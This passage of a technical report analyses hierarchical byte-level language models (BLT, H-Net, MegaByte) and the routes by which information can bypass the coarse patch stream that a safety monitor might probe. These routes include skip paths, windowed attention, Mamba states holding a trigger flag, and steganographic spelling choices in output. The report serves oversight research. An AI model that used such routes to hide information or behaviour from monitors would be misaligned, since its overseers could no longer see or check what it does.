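*Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) used an estimator called soft entropy, which avoids the rapid growth in the number of cells and needs little enough computation to run on large models. It first scales every vector to length one and draws 100 reference directions at random. It then gives each vector 100 weights that add to one, with the largest weights on the directions closest to the vector's own. Averaging the weights over all positions in a sample of text gives a distribution over the 100 directions. The estimator calculates the entropy of this distribution and divides it by the maximum, log 100, to put the result on a scale from 0 to 1.

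To find how much the vectors reveal about a feature X, such as the current token, Conklin and colleagues compare the entropy of all vectors Z with the entropy of those that share a value of the feature:

I(X; Z) = H(Z) − Σ P(x) H(Z | x).

They averaged the results over all layers, mostly on 10,000 samples of web text with up to 512 tokens each.

In OLMo 2 7B, an open model with published training checkpoints, the vectors first gained information about the text that followed. Once the prediction loss began to level off, they lost information about the current token but kept most of their information about the next one. A version with one billion parameters did not show this compression. Across 47 open models, the ratio of information about following text to information about preceding text had a correlation of 0.52 with benchmark performance.

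Most of the information in the OLMo vectors concerned the current token and up to three tokens before it. If patch vectors are similar, much of what a probe finds in the coarse stream will concern the last few words. But Conklin and colleagues tested only token models, and a patch vector also has to support the prediction of several bytes.

Conklin and colleagues' results cannot be converted into throughput. With 100 reference directions, soft entropy cannot exceed log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits, for a vector. The highest value any of the open models reached for the current token was 0.15, which corresponds to about one bit. Yet the vector entering the first layer comes from a table with a separate row for every token, so it would normally identify the token completely. The estimator also ignores the length of the vectors. Conklin and colleagues do not claim to measure the true entropy, and offer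 the values for comparing models on the same data. When they halved the number of reference directions, the values changed but the pattern over training did not.

Comparing the fine and coarse levels might be enough to learn something about a hierarchical model. The method adjusts for the width of the vectors, so a researcher could use it to test whether BLT's fine-level states or its patch vectors contain more information about a given label. The label doesn't have to be a token. Conklin and colleagues also measured how much information the vectors contained about whether people had preferred a response, and this amount had a correlation of 0.76 with benchmark performance. The same calculation could use a label for unwanted behaviour.

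### Where new information falls in byte models

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Byte Language Models* that the total entropy of a text is the same for every reversible way of dividing it into tokens. Longer tokens therefore have to carry more information each.

They then measured the loss at each byte in a two-megabyte sample of text. Besides their own models, they tested public ones, including BLT with a billion parameters and H-Net XL, which is larger than the Large model above. For token models, they divided the loss of each token evenly among its bytes.

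| Model | Bytes with a loss up to 0.001 bits | Up to 0.1 bits | Over 4 bits | Over 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLT 1B | 25.7% | 59.2% | 6.62% | 0.730% |
| H-Net XL, one level | 22.5% | 55.8% | 7.53% | 0.878% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (tokens) | 6.5% | 27.2% | 1.18% | 0.090% |

The H-Net figures leave out tabs, line breaks and curly brackets, on which the model had extreme losses, possibly because its training data contained few of them.

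More than half of all bytes add almost no information. In BLT, about one byte in fifteen adds more than four bits, or one such byte for every three or four patches of average length. The 3.6 bits calculated for an H-Net patch are therefore an average over patches that carry very different amounts of information. The variation shrinks when Wang and colleagues average the byte losses over each token, because tokens tend to combine a surprising byte with the predictable ones after it. BLT starts a new patch at a surprising byte, which should have a similar effect.

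These measurements come from the models' outputs. They show how much new information the global model has to take in as the text goes on, but not how much older content its vectors retain.

Wang and colleagues also measured how often a small byte model agrees with a large one. On a given text, a model with 200 million parameters and one with a billion chose the same most likely byte at 90.6% of positions. A model with 50 million parameters still agreed with the large one at 84.6%. A decoder may likewise need little information from the global model to predict most bytes. If so, the throughput that matters for prediction would be small and concentrated in a minority of positions. But none of these models was hierarchical, and the small ones had an advantage over BLT's local modules because they could use up to 8,192 bytes of context, much more than those modules can read directly. Two models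 can also agree on the most likely byte but assign it quite different probabilities.

The study's closest thing to a throughput test is an experiment on a byte model with a billion parameters, 28 layers and no built-in hierarchy. Wang and colleagues made some of its layers work on a shorter sequence, without further training. They divided the prompt into spans of about four bytes, with boundaries at the bytes that were hard for a smaller model to predict. They averaged the vectors in each span, ran the chosen layers on the averages, and added the resulting changes back to the byte-level vectors.

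When layers 21 to 27 worked this way, performance stayed close to the unmodified model's on tasks including spelling, general knowledge and questions about images. Those layers received one vector of 1,792 numbers for about every four bytes, roughly a quarter of their usual input. Changing earlier layers in the same way reduced performance more, and performance began to recover only when the changed stretch started around layer 17. A token model lost much of its performance almost wherever Wang and colleagues made this change.

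A large part of a byte model's later computation can thus run on a coarse sequence it was not trained to use. But the spans covered only the prompt, and each newly generated byte kept its own vector. The original byte-level vectors also bypassed the shortened layers, so the averages did not have to preserve the details of the text. The result puts an upper bound on how much information those seven layers need, but it does not show how much of the information used to produce an answer bypassed them.

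## Which connections let information skip the coarse stream?

Hourglass, BLT, H-Net and the model in *Dynamic Multi-Byte Prediction With Hierarchical Language Models* all have a skip path from the encoder to the decoder, so information from the most recent bytes can reach the prediction of the next byte without passing through the coarse stream. BLT also links bytes and patches through cross-attention, but this only moves information into and out of the coarse stream, so it isn't another bypass.

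### Why the decoder needs the bytes just written

The global model runs once per patch, so its latest output goes out of date while the decoder writes. In Hourglass, as *Efficient Transformers with Dynamic Token Pooling* (2022) describes it, position t receives the output for group number

⌈(t − k + 1)/k⌉,

where k is the number of symbols in a group and the brackets mean rounding up. With k = 3, positions 3, 4 and 5 all receive the output for group 1, which covers symbols 1 to 3. At position 3 this output is up to date. At position 5, where the model predicts symbol 6, it contains nothing about symbols 4 and 5. Positions 1 and 2 come before the end of the first group, so they receive a learned placeholder vector.

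A decoder that received only the coarse vector would start from the same input at positions 3, 4 and 5. It could keep track of its place in the group, but the symbols already written there would not affect its predictions. If "cat" and "dog" were equally likely, it could write "cag". Pagnoni and colleagues give essentially this reason for BLT's skip path, which feeds the encoder's byte-level states to the decoder so that it can predict each byte from the bytes before it.

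To finish a word, the decoder needs only the identities of the bytes that the latest global output does not cover, which take at most 8 bits each. MegaByte supplies little more, since its local model reads the previous byte directly. Designs with a skip path instead send the encoder's whole state, which in H-Net Large has a nominal capacity of 16,384 bits for every byte. The encoder has already mixed earlier text into this state, so the skip path can carry far more than the decoder needs. How much earlier text the state can contain depends on the encoder's reach, which is how far back it can draw information without the global model.

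### The skip path in each design

Let hₜ be the encoder's state at position t, gₜ the global output available at that position, and dₜ the vector from which the decoder starts. Hourglass simply adds the two:

dₜ = gₜ + hₜ.

The sum then passes through the last block of full-length layers. The next-byte decoder in *Dynamic Multi-Byte Prediction* starts from the same sum. The decoder reuses a stored gₜ between patch boundaries, so only hₜ changes from one byte to the next.

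For H-Net, Hwang and colleagues write the decoder's input as

z = Dechunk(ẑ, p) + Linear(x̂),

where x̂ stands for the encoder's outputs, ẑ for the global model's outputs and p for the boundary predictor's probabilities. Dechunk copies each global output to every byte position until the next boundary. Linear multiplies each encoder state by a learned matrix W, so the input at one position is dₜ = gₜ + Whₜ. The matrix lets training choose which parts of the encoder's state reach the decoder, and how strongly.

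BLT goes further and starts the decoder from the encoder's last layer alone:

D₀ = h.

The global output enters afterwards, through cross-attention in the decoder's layers. Each layer adds its results to what it receives, so after six layers the decoder's state is

D₆ = h + Σ (Aₗ + Tₗ), summed over layers l = 1 to 6,

where Aₗ is what cross-attention adds in layer l and Tₗ is what the rest of that layer adds. The encoder's state is still a term in the sum at the end. If every Aₗ were zero, the encoder and decoder together would still form a small byte-level language model.

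The number of values on each route follows from the published dimensions:

| Design | Decoder's starting vector | Numbers on the skip path for each number from the global model |
|---|---|---|
| Hourglass, groups of three | gₜ + hₜ | 3 |
| BLT 8B | hₜ | 1.4 |
| H-Net Large, one level | gₜ + Whₜ | 4.8 |
| Multi-byte model, next-byte decoder | gₜ + hₜ | about 3 |

In designs that add two vectors of equal width, the ratio equals the average patch length. BLT's ratio is lower because its global model uses vectors 3.2 times as wide as its encoder's. These ratios compare capacity and don't measure how much information actually flows.

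In H-Net, a probe at the input to the global model can read part of what the skip path carries. The encoder's state at the first byte of each patch becomes the patch vector, and the skip path also sends a transformed copy of that state to the decoder. Patches average 4.8 bytes, so the probe covers about one in five skip vectors. The states for the other bytes go only to the decoder. Some of their content may reach the global model through the next patch vector, but by then H-Net has already written the bytes those states influenced.

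The two-level version of H-Net has a skip path at each level, and a probe on the inner, coarser stream misses both. A probe on the vectors entering the outer stream covers the inner skip path, which starts from those vectors, but still misses the byte-level one.

H-Net also has a much narrower route through the boundary predictor. Before copying the global outputs to the byte positions, Dechunk blends each one with its predecessors:

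z̄ⱼ = Pⱼẑⱼ + (1 − Pⱼ)z̄ⱼ₋₁.

Pⱼ is the probability that the boundary predictor assigned to the start of patch j. If it is 0.8, the decoder receives 80% of the new output and 20% of the previous blend. The predictor computes Pⱼ from the encoder's states, so one number per patch affects the decoder without passing through the global model. Pⱼ lies between 0.5 and 1 because H-Net starts a patch only when the probability is at least 0.5. A monitor that reads the global outputs would also need the Pⱼ values to work out exactly what the decoder receives.

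### How H-Net keeps the skip path useful

Hwang and colleagues use the encoder both to compress the text into vectors for the global model and to preserve fine detail for the decoder. The same state serves both purposes, although the best representation for one may not suit the other. They considered adding a learned matrix to the skip path, to the global model's input, or to both. They chose the skip path alone because a matrix on the global model's input disrupted training, and matrices on both routes performed worse despite the extra parameters.

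Hwang and colleagues start the matrix in this skip connection close to zero, so early in training the decoder gets almost all its input from the global model. The skip path gains influence only as training adjusts the matrix. They intend this to encourage use of the global model's depth, with the skip path in a complementary role. This helps monitoring of the coarse stream at first, but it doesn't limit how large the matrix can become. They also note that the near-zero start mattered in earlier versions of H-Net and may matter less now that different parts of the model have different learning rates.

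Hwang and colleagues also normalize the vectors at the end of the encoder, the global model and the decoder, which helps preserve the skip path's influence. In a network of this type, vectors tend to grow as successive layers add to them, and the global model has many more layers than the encoder. If its outputs were fifty times as large as the encoder's states, the sum of the two would be almost the same as the global output alone, and the fine detail would have little effect. Normalization brings the two contributions to a comparable scale, so information that bypasses the coarse stream can still affect the result. Hwang and colleagues describe the fine-grained details as essential for turning the compressed sequence back into text.

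A comparison by Hwang and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much these refinements help. They trained two models that cut the text at spaces, but only one had the extra normalization, the matrix on the skip path and the separate learning rates. At the Large size, the loss was 0.755 bits per byte with these features and 0.760 without them. At the XL size, the losses were 0.726 and 0.733. The figures don't isolate the effect of the matrix, because that model had all three changes. They also don't measure the effect of the skip path itself, because both models had one.

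A researcher could check this more directly by running H-Net's published weights on ordinary text and comparing the size of Whₜ with that of gₜ at each byte. A small Whₜ would suggest that the skip path matters little but would not prove it, because a decoder can amplify a weak signal. The comparison would be more informative if it separated the first byte of a patch, when the global output is fresh, from later bytes.

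### A skip around the global model that starts from patch vectors

*Dynamic Multi-Byte Prediction* adds another decoder, which predicts several bytes at once to speed up generation. Its starting vector is

dₜ = gₜ + pₜ,

where pₜ is the patch vector that the encoder's output produced before the global model processed it. The model copies the sum to each byte position of the patch. This connection skips the global model's layers, but it does not skip the compression, because each pₜ is an average over the fine-level states of a whole patch.

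This decoder's prediction of a byte depends on the earlier text only through the patch vectors entering the global model, apart from the information in where the boundaries fall, because both gₜ and pₜ are computed from those vectors. A probe at the entrance to the global model would therefore cover both routes, while a probe at the exit would miss whatever pₜ contributed. Neither probe would cover the skip path in the next-byte decoder, because that path starts from the fine-level states.

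The results also indicate how often a model can predict text without seeing the most recent bytes. At each step, the next-byte decoder supplies one byte. The model then accepts further bytes from the other decoder, which sees only patch-level vectors, as long as their predicted probability stays above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, the model accepted between 46% and 52% of these candidate bytes on five tasks. In a separate sample of 100 steps with six candidates each, it accepted an average of 3.05 per step. The next-byte decoder added one byte per step, so about three quarters of the text in that sample came from the patch-level decoder.

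A high acceptance rate shows that the model was confident in its predictions, but not that they were accurate. A simpler version that predicted each future byte independently had 58% to 65% of its candidates accepted, but at a similar speed it did worse on the tasks. In the main model, lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.7 raised acceptance from 50.1% to 56.7% and lowered average performance by about three points. The experiments used a model with 373 million parameters and patches of about three bytes, so it only had to predict a few bytes ahead. The results suggest that many bytes do not need a fine-level skip path, but a sizeable minority do.

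The model can also check every candidate with its next-byte decoder before accepting it. The fast decoder then only proposes text, and the next-byte decoder, which can access fine-level states, determines what the model writes. So a setting the operator chooses when generating text can affect whether the patch vectors are a bottleneck for a given byte, even if the weights stay the same.

### Why cross-attention is not a bypass

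Attention scores relevance by comparing a query from the position that collects information with a key from each position that supplies it. The content it averages is called the values. In cross-attention, the queries come from one sequence and the keys and values from another. Whether cross-attention bypasses the coarse stream depends on where the values come from and where the result goes.

In BLT's encoder, the queries come from the patch vectors and the values come from fine-level states. Each patch vector starts as a pooled summary of its bytes. Cross-attention then adds a weighted average of their values:

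Pⱼ ← Pⱼ + Wₒ Σᵢ aⱼᵢ V(hᵢ), summed over the bytes i in patch j.

The weights aⱼᵢ come from matching queries with keys, V produces the values, and Wₒ is a learned matrix. A mask restricts each patch to its own bytes. Several attention heads do this in parallel, so one part of the patch vector can focus on the first letter of a word and another on its ending. The result goes into the vector that enters the global model, so this connection feeds the coarse stream.

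The roles are reversed in the decoder, where the queries come from byte positions and the values come from the global model's outputs. The compute formula in Pagnoni et al. implies that each byte attends to the pieces of a single patch vector. The byte can divide its attention among those pieces differently in every layer. The fine-level states influence which pieces it reads, but the content it reads has come through the global model.

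Cross-attention therefore widens the channel into and out of the coarse stream without letting information bypass it. If a developer removed the skip connection D₀ = h and gave the decoder no other source of byte-level information, cross-attention alone would not let recent bytes reach the prediction directly. With the skip connection in place, every byte position receives information from both the connection and the coarse stream. Its later states mix the two, so it would be hard to determine by probing the decoder which route a piece of information had taken.

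When Pagnoni and colleagues varied which decoder layers attend to the patch vectors, they also tested a version without any cross-attention. Its loss on text like the training data was 0.866 bits per byte, compared with 0.844 when every encoder and decoder layer had cross-attention. The difference is about 0.1 bits for a patch of 4.5 bytes.

| Cross-attention | Text like the training data | Common Crawl (web pages) | Wikipedia | GitHub (code) |
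|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.866 | 0.892 | 0.833 | 0.446 |
| Encoder, all layers; decoder, none | 0.891 | 0.915 | 0.830 | 0.442 |
| Encoder, last layer; decoder, all layers | 0.846 | 0.871 | 0.823 | 0.443 |
| Encoder and decoder, all layers | 0.844 | 0.868 | 0.828 | 0.443 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from cross-attention in the decoder. Cross-attention in the encoder alone raised the loss on the training distribution, although those runs did not initialize the queries from pooled bytes, which Pagnoni and colleagues found necessary for encoder cross-attention to help. The benefit was largest on web pages and small on Wikipedia and code. They also report that the benefit grows with patch size, which makes sense because one vector then has to help predict more bytes.

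The experiment doesn't show how much the model relies on the skip path, because it varied only the cross-attention and the starting point of its queries. A model could draw more from the global outputs and still use fine-level states for the behaviour a monitor is meant to detect.

### Attention that does reach past the summaries

Cross-attention becomes a bypass when later layers use it to read fine-level states directly. Leng, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied such a design in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Hierarchical Sparse Attention Models*. Their token model for very long texts runs all its layers on every token, so it has no global model in BLT's sense. But it also condenses groups of tokens into summary vectors, which people might want to monitor for the same reasons as patch vectors.

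Halfway through its layers, the model divides the text into chunks of 64 tokens and computes one summary vector, called a landmark, for each chunk. At a later layer, each token position compares its query with the landmarks of earlier chunks and selects the eight that match best. It then reads the individual tokens in those chunks:

Oₜ = Σᵢ wₜᵢ Attention(Qₜ, Kᵢ, Vᵢ), summed over the selected chunks i.

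Each Kᵢ and Vᵢ has a separate entry for every token in the chunk. The landmarks determine which chunks the position reads and the weight wₜᵢ each one gets, but the content comes from the token-level entries. A monitor that read only the landmarks and queries could therefore identify which chunks the model read from, but not what information it retrieved.

The design finds and tracks details in long texts better than models that compress their whole history. On three tasks that test this, the best version, with about 240 million parameters, averaged 87.9% at 4,000 tokens, its training length, and 79.8% at 32 million. Mamba-2 fell from 65.4% at 4,000 tokens to 1.1% at 32,000. Leng and colleagues attribute this kind of failure to the loss of specific details when a model compresses its history into a fixed-size state. Developers who want exact recall over long texts therefore have a practical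 reason to let later layers bypass the summaries.

Adding the same mechanism to the decoder of a BLT-style model would let the model use fine-level states from distant patches without involving the global model. Adding it inside the global model would bring new byte-level content into the coarse stream partway through. A probe at the global model's entrance would miss that content, but a probe at the exit might detect it.

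The paper also uses the term "Bypassing Residual Path" for the way a layer combines retrieved information with its existing state, not for skipping the landmarks. The retrieved information passes through the layer's feedforward network before it can affect the next layer, whereas an ordinary residual connection would also add it directly.

### An image network with its bottleneck set to zero

In *Training-Free Bottleneck Width Planning for Convolutional Autoencoders*, Guo (2026) demonstrated what skip paths can do by training U-Nets to reproduce small greyscale images. The shrinking half of each network has three stages and ends in a 4 × 4 grid of positions. Skip paths connect each stage to the matching stage of the enlarging half.

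Guo first removed the skip paths, so that information had to pass through the bottleneck, and tested how wide the bottleneck had to be. The target was an error no more than 1% of the error from always guessing the average training image. A calculation based on correlations between neighbouring pixels gave widths between 272 and 720 numbers, depending on the dataset. Seven of the eleven networks met the target at these widths, and the other four met it with 16 more numbers.

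With the skip paths restored and the bottleneck fixed at zero, all eleven networks met the same target. The median error was 0.071%, and the worst was 0.109%. Networks with a very narrow bottleneck also met it in every case. The skip paths carried between 30.5 and 80.7 times as many numbers as the calculated bottleneck, with a median of 56. Guo cautions that this ratio compares raw counts, not bits.

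Good performance alone does not show that the information a network used went through its bottleneck, so it is not enough to justify monitoring there. In Guo's networks, a monitor on the bottleneck would have read only zeros while the output reproduced the input almost perfectly.

### Why prediction differs from reconstruction

The result applies only partly to language models, because in reconstruction the input already contains the target. Each skip path in Guo's networks starts from a version of the image the network must reproduce, and together the paths carry 28 numbers for every pixel, more than enough to copy it. A language model has to predict a byte that is not yet in its input, so its decoder can't copy that byte from a skip path, however much detail the path carries.

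The difference can be written with mutual information. Let Y be the correct output, S the content of the skip path and M the content of the coarse stream. Then

I(Y; S, M) = I(Y; S) + I(Y; M | S).

The last term is the information that the coarse stream adds beyond what S provides. In Guo's task, S determines the image almost completely, so this term is close to zero. In a language model, S contains recent text, which may determine the last letters of a word but often leaves several possible next words. Earlier text can narrow these down, but information from text beyond the encoder's reach has to come through M.

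The formula counts only bits, so it leaves out computation, which may be the larger part of the global model's contribution. If the skip path carried the entire text so far, the last term would be zero, but a decoder with a few layers might be unable to solve a problem that 32 wide layers could. A more practical measure is how much worse the decoder's predictions become without the global model, which depends on the decoder's abilities as well as the information it receives.

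Guo also trained the networks with the bottleneck set to zero from the start, so they had to learn to use the skip paths. The experiment shows that these paths were sufficient, but not that a network with a working bottleneck would leave it unused. Similarly, a language model trained with its global output at zero would learn to predict as well as it could from the local modules, but this wouldn't show how much a normally trained model relies on each route.

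Some language tasks are closer to reconstruction than ordinary prediction is, because the answer is already in the input. For example, a prompt might contain a password that the model repeats a few words later. The global model might supply the decision to repeat the password, while the skip path supplies its characters. A monitor on the coarse stream could then detect the decision but not recover the password. If the local modules could also trigger the copying, perhaps after a familiar phrase like "the password is", the coarse stream might contain no sign of the decision or the password.

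## Must information from earlier patches pass through the global model?

That depends on how much earlier text the local modules can access. If a local module processes each patch separately, any information from earlier patches must come through the coarse stream. If it can access text across patch boundaries, only information from text beyond its reach must pass through the global model.

### The reach of windowed attention

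In each attention layer of BLT's local modules, a byte can attend only to the 512 bytes before it. A second layer reaches further back because the states it reads already contain information from their own windows.

Suppose that each byte of "The cat sat." can attend to the three bytes before it. In the first layer, the state for the space after "cat" takes in the letters c, a and t. In the second layer, the last letter of "sat" reads the state of that space, so it can pick up the "c" from six bytes back, in the previous patch. Every further layer adds another window. If Rₗ is the reach after l layers and w is the window, then

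Rₗ = Rₗ₋₁ + w, with R₀ = 0, so Rₗ = l × w.

BLT 8B has one encoder layer and six decoder layers. The decoder starts from the encoder's states, so the seven layers act as one stack with a reach of 7 × 512 = 3,584 bytes, or about 800 patches of average length. The exact reach may differ by a few bytes because the window may or may not include the current byte, and the encoder also looks up sequences of up to eight bytes.

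This calculation assumes that the decoder's window crosses patch boundaries. Pagnoni and colleagues say that the encoder's window does, stopping only at the start of a document. They include a decoder window in their compute formula and give 512 bytes as the size of all fixed windows, but don't say whether the decoder's window crosses patches. It very likely does, since a 512-byte window would make little sense inside patches of 4.5 bytes. If it didn't, only the encoder layer would reach into earlier patches, and the limit would be about 512 bytes, or 114 patches. The decoder's attention mask in the released code would show which figure is right.

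The smaller BLT models have a longer reach than the largest one. The models with one, two and four billion parameters have nine decoder layers, which gives them a reach of 5,120 bytes. In the scaling experiments they trained on contexts of about 8,000 bytes, so their local modules could in principle use information from more than half of the context.

A limit on how far the local layers can reach matters little if it exceeds the length of the text. Hwang and colleagues trained a version of SpaceByte with eight windowed layers on each side of the global model and a window of 1,024 bytes. Together, those 16 layers could reach 16,384 bytes, twice the length of the training sequences.

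The decoder can also attend to its own earlier states, which already contain outputs from the global model. A monitor that reads only the newest patch vector could therefore miss information that the global model supplied hundreds of bytes earlier and the decoder has only now retrieved. A monitor that reads every patch vector could still have detected that information, because it crossed the coarse stream when the global model supplied it.

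### Local modules that restart at each patch

In the basic MegaByte design of Yu and colleagues, the local model processes each patch separately and gets information about earlier patches only through the global model. At the first position in a patch, a learned padding vector replaces even the previous byte, so the local model predicts the first byte from the global model's output alone.

Yu and colleagues also describe an optional extension called cross-patch attention, which lets each layer of the local model attend to the last r positions of the previous patch as well as to its own patch. They intended this to let the global model focus on more distant context. They do not give the value of r, but each layer extends the local model's reach by at most one patch. Their text model had 18 local layers and eight-byte patches, so its local model could reach back at most 18 patches, or 144 bytes.

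"MEGABYTE: Predicting Million-byte Sequences with Multiscale Transformers" tests cross-patch attention on scientific papers, audio and images. The table gives the loss in bits per byte. The full model includes cross-patch attention, so the local model in a system called MegaByte may not restart at each patch.

| Data | Patch length | Full model | Without cross-patch attention | Without global model |
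|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers | 8 bytes | 0.687 | 0.678 | 1.373 |
| Audio | 32 bytes | 3.477 | 3.481 | 3.659 |
| Images | 192 bytes | 3.158 | 3.259 | 3.181 |

On text, the model did slightly better without cross-patch attention. Yu and colleagues kept the training compute equal, so removing cross-patch attention allowed for larger networks. The text model without it had 921 million parameters in the global model and 350 million in the local model, compared with 758 million and 262 million with it. The result therefore doesn't show that cross-patch attention is useless. It is still encouraging for monitoring, because a developer could have removed this route between patches and used the compute for larger networks without losing performance on this dataset.

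Removing the entire global model doubled the loss on text with eight-byte patches, but on images it increased the loss less than removing the link between neighbouring patches did. Each 192-byte image patch covers eight by eight pixels, and most of what helps to predict a pixel is probably nearby. These figures suggest that the global model contributes less to prediction when the local model has more nearby data, although a small increase in bits per byte can still matter for an image's overall composition.

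Another variant shows that an encoder can read across patches without creating a bypass. Yu and colleagues added three convolutional layers before the division into patches. These layers combine each byte with a few bytes before it. Their filters cover three, five and seven bytes, so together they reach back 2 + 4 + 6 = 12 bytes. The patch vectors therefore contain some information from preceding patches, but they go only to the global model, so the local model can receive that information only through it. In BLT and H-Net, the encoder's reach matters because a skip path takes its states to the decoder.

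### A running state with no fixed limit

The Mamba-2 layers in H-Net's outer modules carry a running state across patch boundaries, with no window limiting how far back it reaches. H-Net stores this state between steps during generation. In principle, a byte at the start of a text can therefore affect the outer modules at any later point.

A Mamba-2 layer has several memories, one in each of its heads, and updates them separately. In simplified form, each update is

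Hₜ = exp(−aΔₜ) Hₜ₋₁ + Δₜ xₜbₜᵀ.

Here Hₜ is the memory after byte t, xₜ is the content to store, and bₜ works as an address for that content. The positive number a is fixed after training. The layer computes Δₜ from the input, and this one number controls both how much of the old memory fades and how strongly the new byte enters. When the layer reads the memory at byte t, it has multiplied the contribution of an earlier byte s by

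exp(−a(Δₛ₊₁ + … + Δₜ)).

If aΔ averages 0.01, half of a contribution remains after 69 bytes and less than 1% after 500. If it averages 0.0001, half remains after about 6,900 bytes. The layer can also ignore a byte by setting Δ close to zero, which leaves the memory almost unchanged. One head could use this to store a single fact, such as the presence of a trigger phrase, for as long as Δ stays small.

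The encoder's state is large. Hwang and colleagues count about 6D² parameters in a Mamba-2 layer of width D, which fits the usual design of doubling the width inside the layer. In H-Net Large, that gives 2,048 internal channels. With the common setting of 128 memory entries per channel, each layer's state has 262,144 numbers. The four encoder layers together have about 1.05 million, as many as the text-dependent numbers in 1,024 incoming patch vectors. The decoder's state is the same size. At 16 bits per number, the encoder's state has 256 times as many bits as a training sequence of 8,192 bytes.

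Its usable capacity is much smaller. The address bₜ has 128 entries, so at most 128 addresses can be mutually perpendicular, and a head can keep at most 128 contributions fully separate. Beyond that, reading one also retrieves parts of others. Earlier layers can combine several bytes before storing them, so the limit is not 128 bytes of text, but an exact copy of a long passage would be difficult to keep. A password from thousands of bytes ago would be more likely to get lost than a yes-or-no flag. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that recurrent layers like these gain efficiency but retrieve information less precisely.

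### How far local layers draw in practice

These limits describe what a module could reach. A trained model may use much less, especially when a large global model can handle distant text.

MIT HAN Lab's *Why Stacking Sliding Windows Can't See Very Far* argues mathematically that the effective reach of windowed attention is proportional to the window size, regardless of the number of layers. Repeated averaging dilutes distant information, and residual connections weaken it further.

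To illustrate the dilution in BLT 8B, suppose for simplicity that each layer takes an even average over its 512-byte window. Each layer then carries information forward a random distance of up to 512 bytes, and the total over seven layers exceeds 3,072 bytes with a probability of 1/7!, or 1 in 5,040. The furthest seventh of the reach therefore receives about 0.02% of the weight. If half of each layer's output also came from the residual connection, only 1/128 of the weight would be on paths averaged in all seven layers, and the furthest seventh's share would fall to about 1 in 645,000.

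However, trained attention does not average evenly, and it can concentrate on a single byte at the far edge of the window and pass its content on layer by layer. The calculation suggests that this will rarely happen by accident, but a model could learn to do it if training rewarded it. The effective reach is probably the better estimate for ordinary text, but a guarantee about rare behaviour must be based on the full 3,584 bytes.

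Hwang and colleagues' results for byte models without a hierarchy fit this argument. One model had 16 layers with an attention window of 1,024 bytes, so its stacked windows nominally covered the whole training sequence. Its loss was 0.859 bits per byte, compared with 0.845 for a version in which every byte could attend directly to all earlier ones. If stacked windows were as good as direct access, the two losses should have been about equal. However, the full-attention version also used more than twice as much compute per byte, which may explain some of the improvement. A Mamba-2 model with the same compute as the windowed model also reached 0.845, so its running state was at least as useful as full attention for average prediction, which depends mostly on nearby text.

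The evidence on Mamba's reach mainly concerns texts longer than those in training. According to *Probing Length Generalization in Mamba via Image Reconstruction* (2026), the original work on Mamba reported promising results on longer sequences, but later studies often found failures across a wide range of language tasks. *DeciMamba* (2024) attributes the problem to a limited effective reach. It found that language models with 80 million parameters collected information over a greater average distance as the context grew, but that information spread poorly once sequences exceeded the training length. *LongMamba* (2025) traces the failure to particular channels that should capture information from the whole text but stop doing so on longer inputs.

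These findings suggest that H-Net's local route becomes unreliable beyond the training length of 8,192 bytes, or about 1,700 patches, but they give little reason to think it fails within that length. None of these studies examined the local modules of a hierarchical model. They tested models made of Mamba layers, where those layers have to carry all the long-range information. H-Net also has a global Transformer that can carry this information, so its local layers may never learn to carry much over long distances.

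A developer can also lengthen the reach after training. *LongMamba* does so without retraining, and *Mamba Modulation* (2025) improves performance on long texts in both Mamba and Mamba-2 by rescaling the part of the layer corresponding to *a* in the formula above. If someone applied such a method to H-Net's outer layers, the byte-level route would work better over long distances, and an earlier evaluation of a monitor might no longer hold.

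The evidence about the global route is clearer in MegaByte. Yu and colleagues found that its predictions on books kept improving throughout a context of 8,192 bytes. Even with cross-patch attention, a local model with 24 layers and eight-byte patches could reach back only 192 bytes, so the benefit of text from thousands of bytes back must have come through the global model. Doubling the context to 16,384 bytes did not reduce the loss further; it was 0.879 bits per byte, compared with 0.875 for the shorter context.

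### Why H-Net uses Mamba in its outer modules

Hwang and colleagues chose Mamba-2 layers after comparing them with windowed attention. They trained H-Net Large on 36 billion tokens with four combinations of layers in the encoder and decoder. One combination used four Mamba-2 layers in each, one used two Transformer layers in each, and two used a mixture. Each Transformer layer replaced two Mamba-2 layers, which kept the parameter counts about equal.

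The version with only Mamba-2 layers performed best, and performance fell as Transformer layers replaced them. The version with only Transformer layers was by far the worst, although it used more compute. It also compressed the text poorly, so it ran the global model more often. The versions ranked the same in a model that cuts the text at spaces, so the advantage of Mamba-2 layers does not depend on learned boundaries.

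Hwang and colleagues repeated the test with tokens as input to find out whether Mamba is simply better at handling bytes. Mamba layers still helped considerably. The researchers concluded that Mamba's advantage lies in compressing information for the next level, since Mamba and Transformer layers perform about equally well in ordinary token models. Mamba layers have to summarize the past in a fixed-size state, which may make them well suited to producing patch vectors. But on human DNA, an encoder with three Mamba-2 layers and one Transformer layer did slightly better than one with four Mamba-2 layers.

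This result does not establish that H-Net benefits from bypassing the global model, although the two extremes do differ in reach. Four Transformer layers with windows of 1,024 bytes can reach 4,096 bytes, half of the training sequence, whereas Mamba-2 layers have no fixed limit. The experiment changed the encoder and decoder together, and the encoder supplies both the patch vectors and the skip path. If Mamba improves the patch vectors, as Hwang and colleagues believe, the model may rely more on the coarse stream. The Mamba versions also mixed information between positions in four layers on each side instead of two.

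H-Net's encoder must carry information across patch boundaries for the coarse stream to work, because each patch vector comes from the state at the patch's first byte. If the encoder cleared its state at every boundary, each vector would carry information about only that byte. The encoder could instead clear its state right after the first byte, once it had produced the patch vector. If H-Net still performed well with this change and a similar reset in the decoder, Mamba's advantage would not depend on a long local route.

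### Information that returns through the text

While a model is writing, information can also pass from one patch to the next through its output, because the encoder reads every byte the model has written. Suppose a much earlier instruction asks for an answer in French. The global model has to pass on the decision to use French when the answer begins. After a few French words, the local modules can detect the language from the text and keep spelling words in French without receiving the instruction again. A monitor that checks the coarse stream only occasionally might miss the moment when the decision passed through it.

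This route can extend a limited reach. In BLT, the local modules could keep a phrase within reach throughout a text by repeating it every 3,000 bytes. Anyone reading the output would see the repetition, unless the model encoded the information in something inconspicuous, such as a choice between two spellings. The model doesn't choose the bytes of a prompt, so it cannot use this route while reading one, and the limit of 3,584 bytes holds.

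In basic MegaByte, even text the model has already written can affect a later patch only through the global model, because the local model has no access to the previous patch's bytes.

### Where the global model is the only route

| Design | Furthest the local modules can reach into earlier patches | Text that can arrive only through the global model |
|---|---|---|
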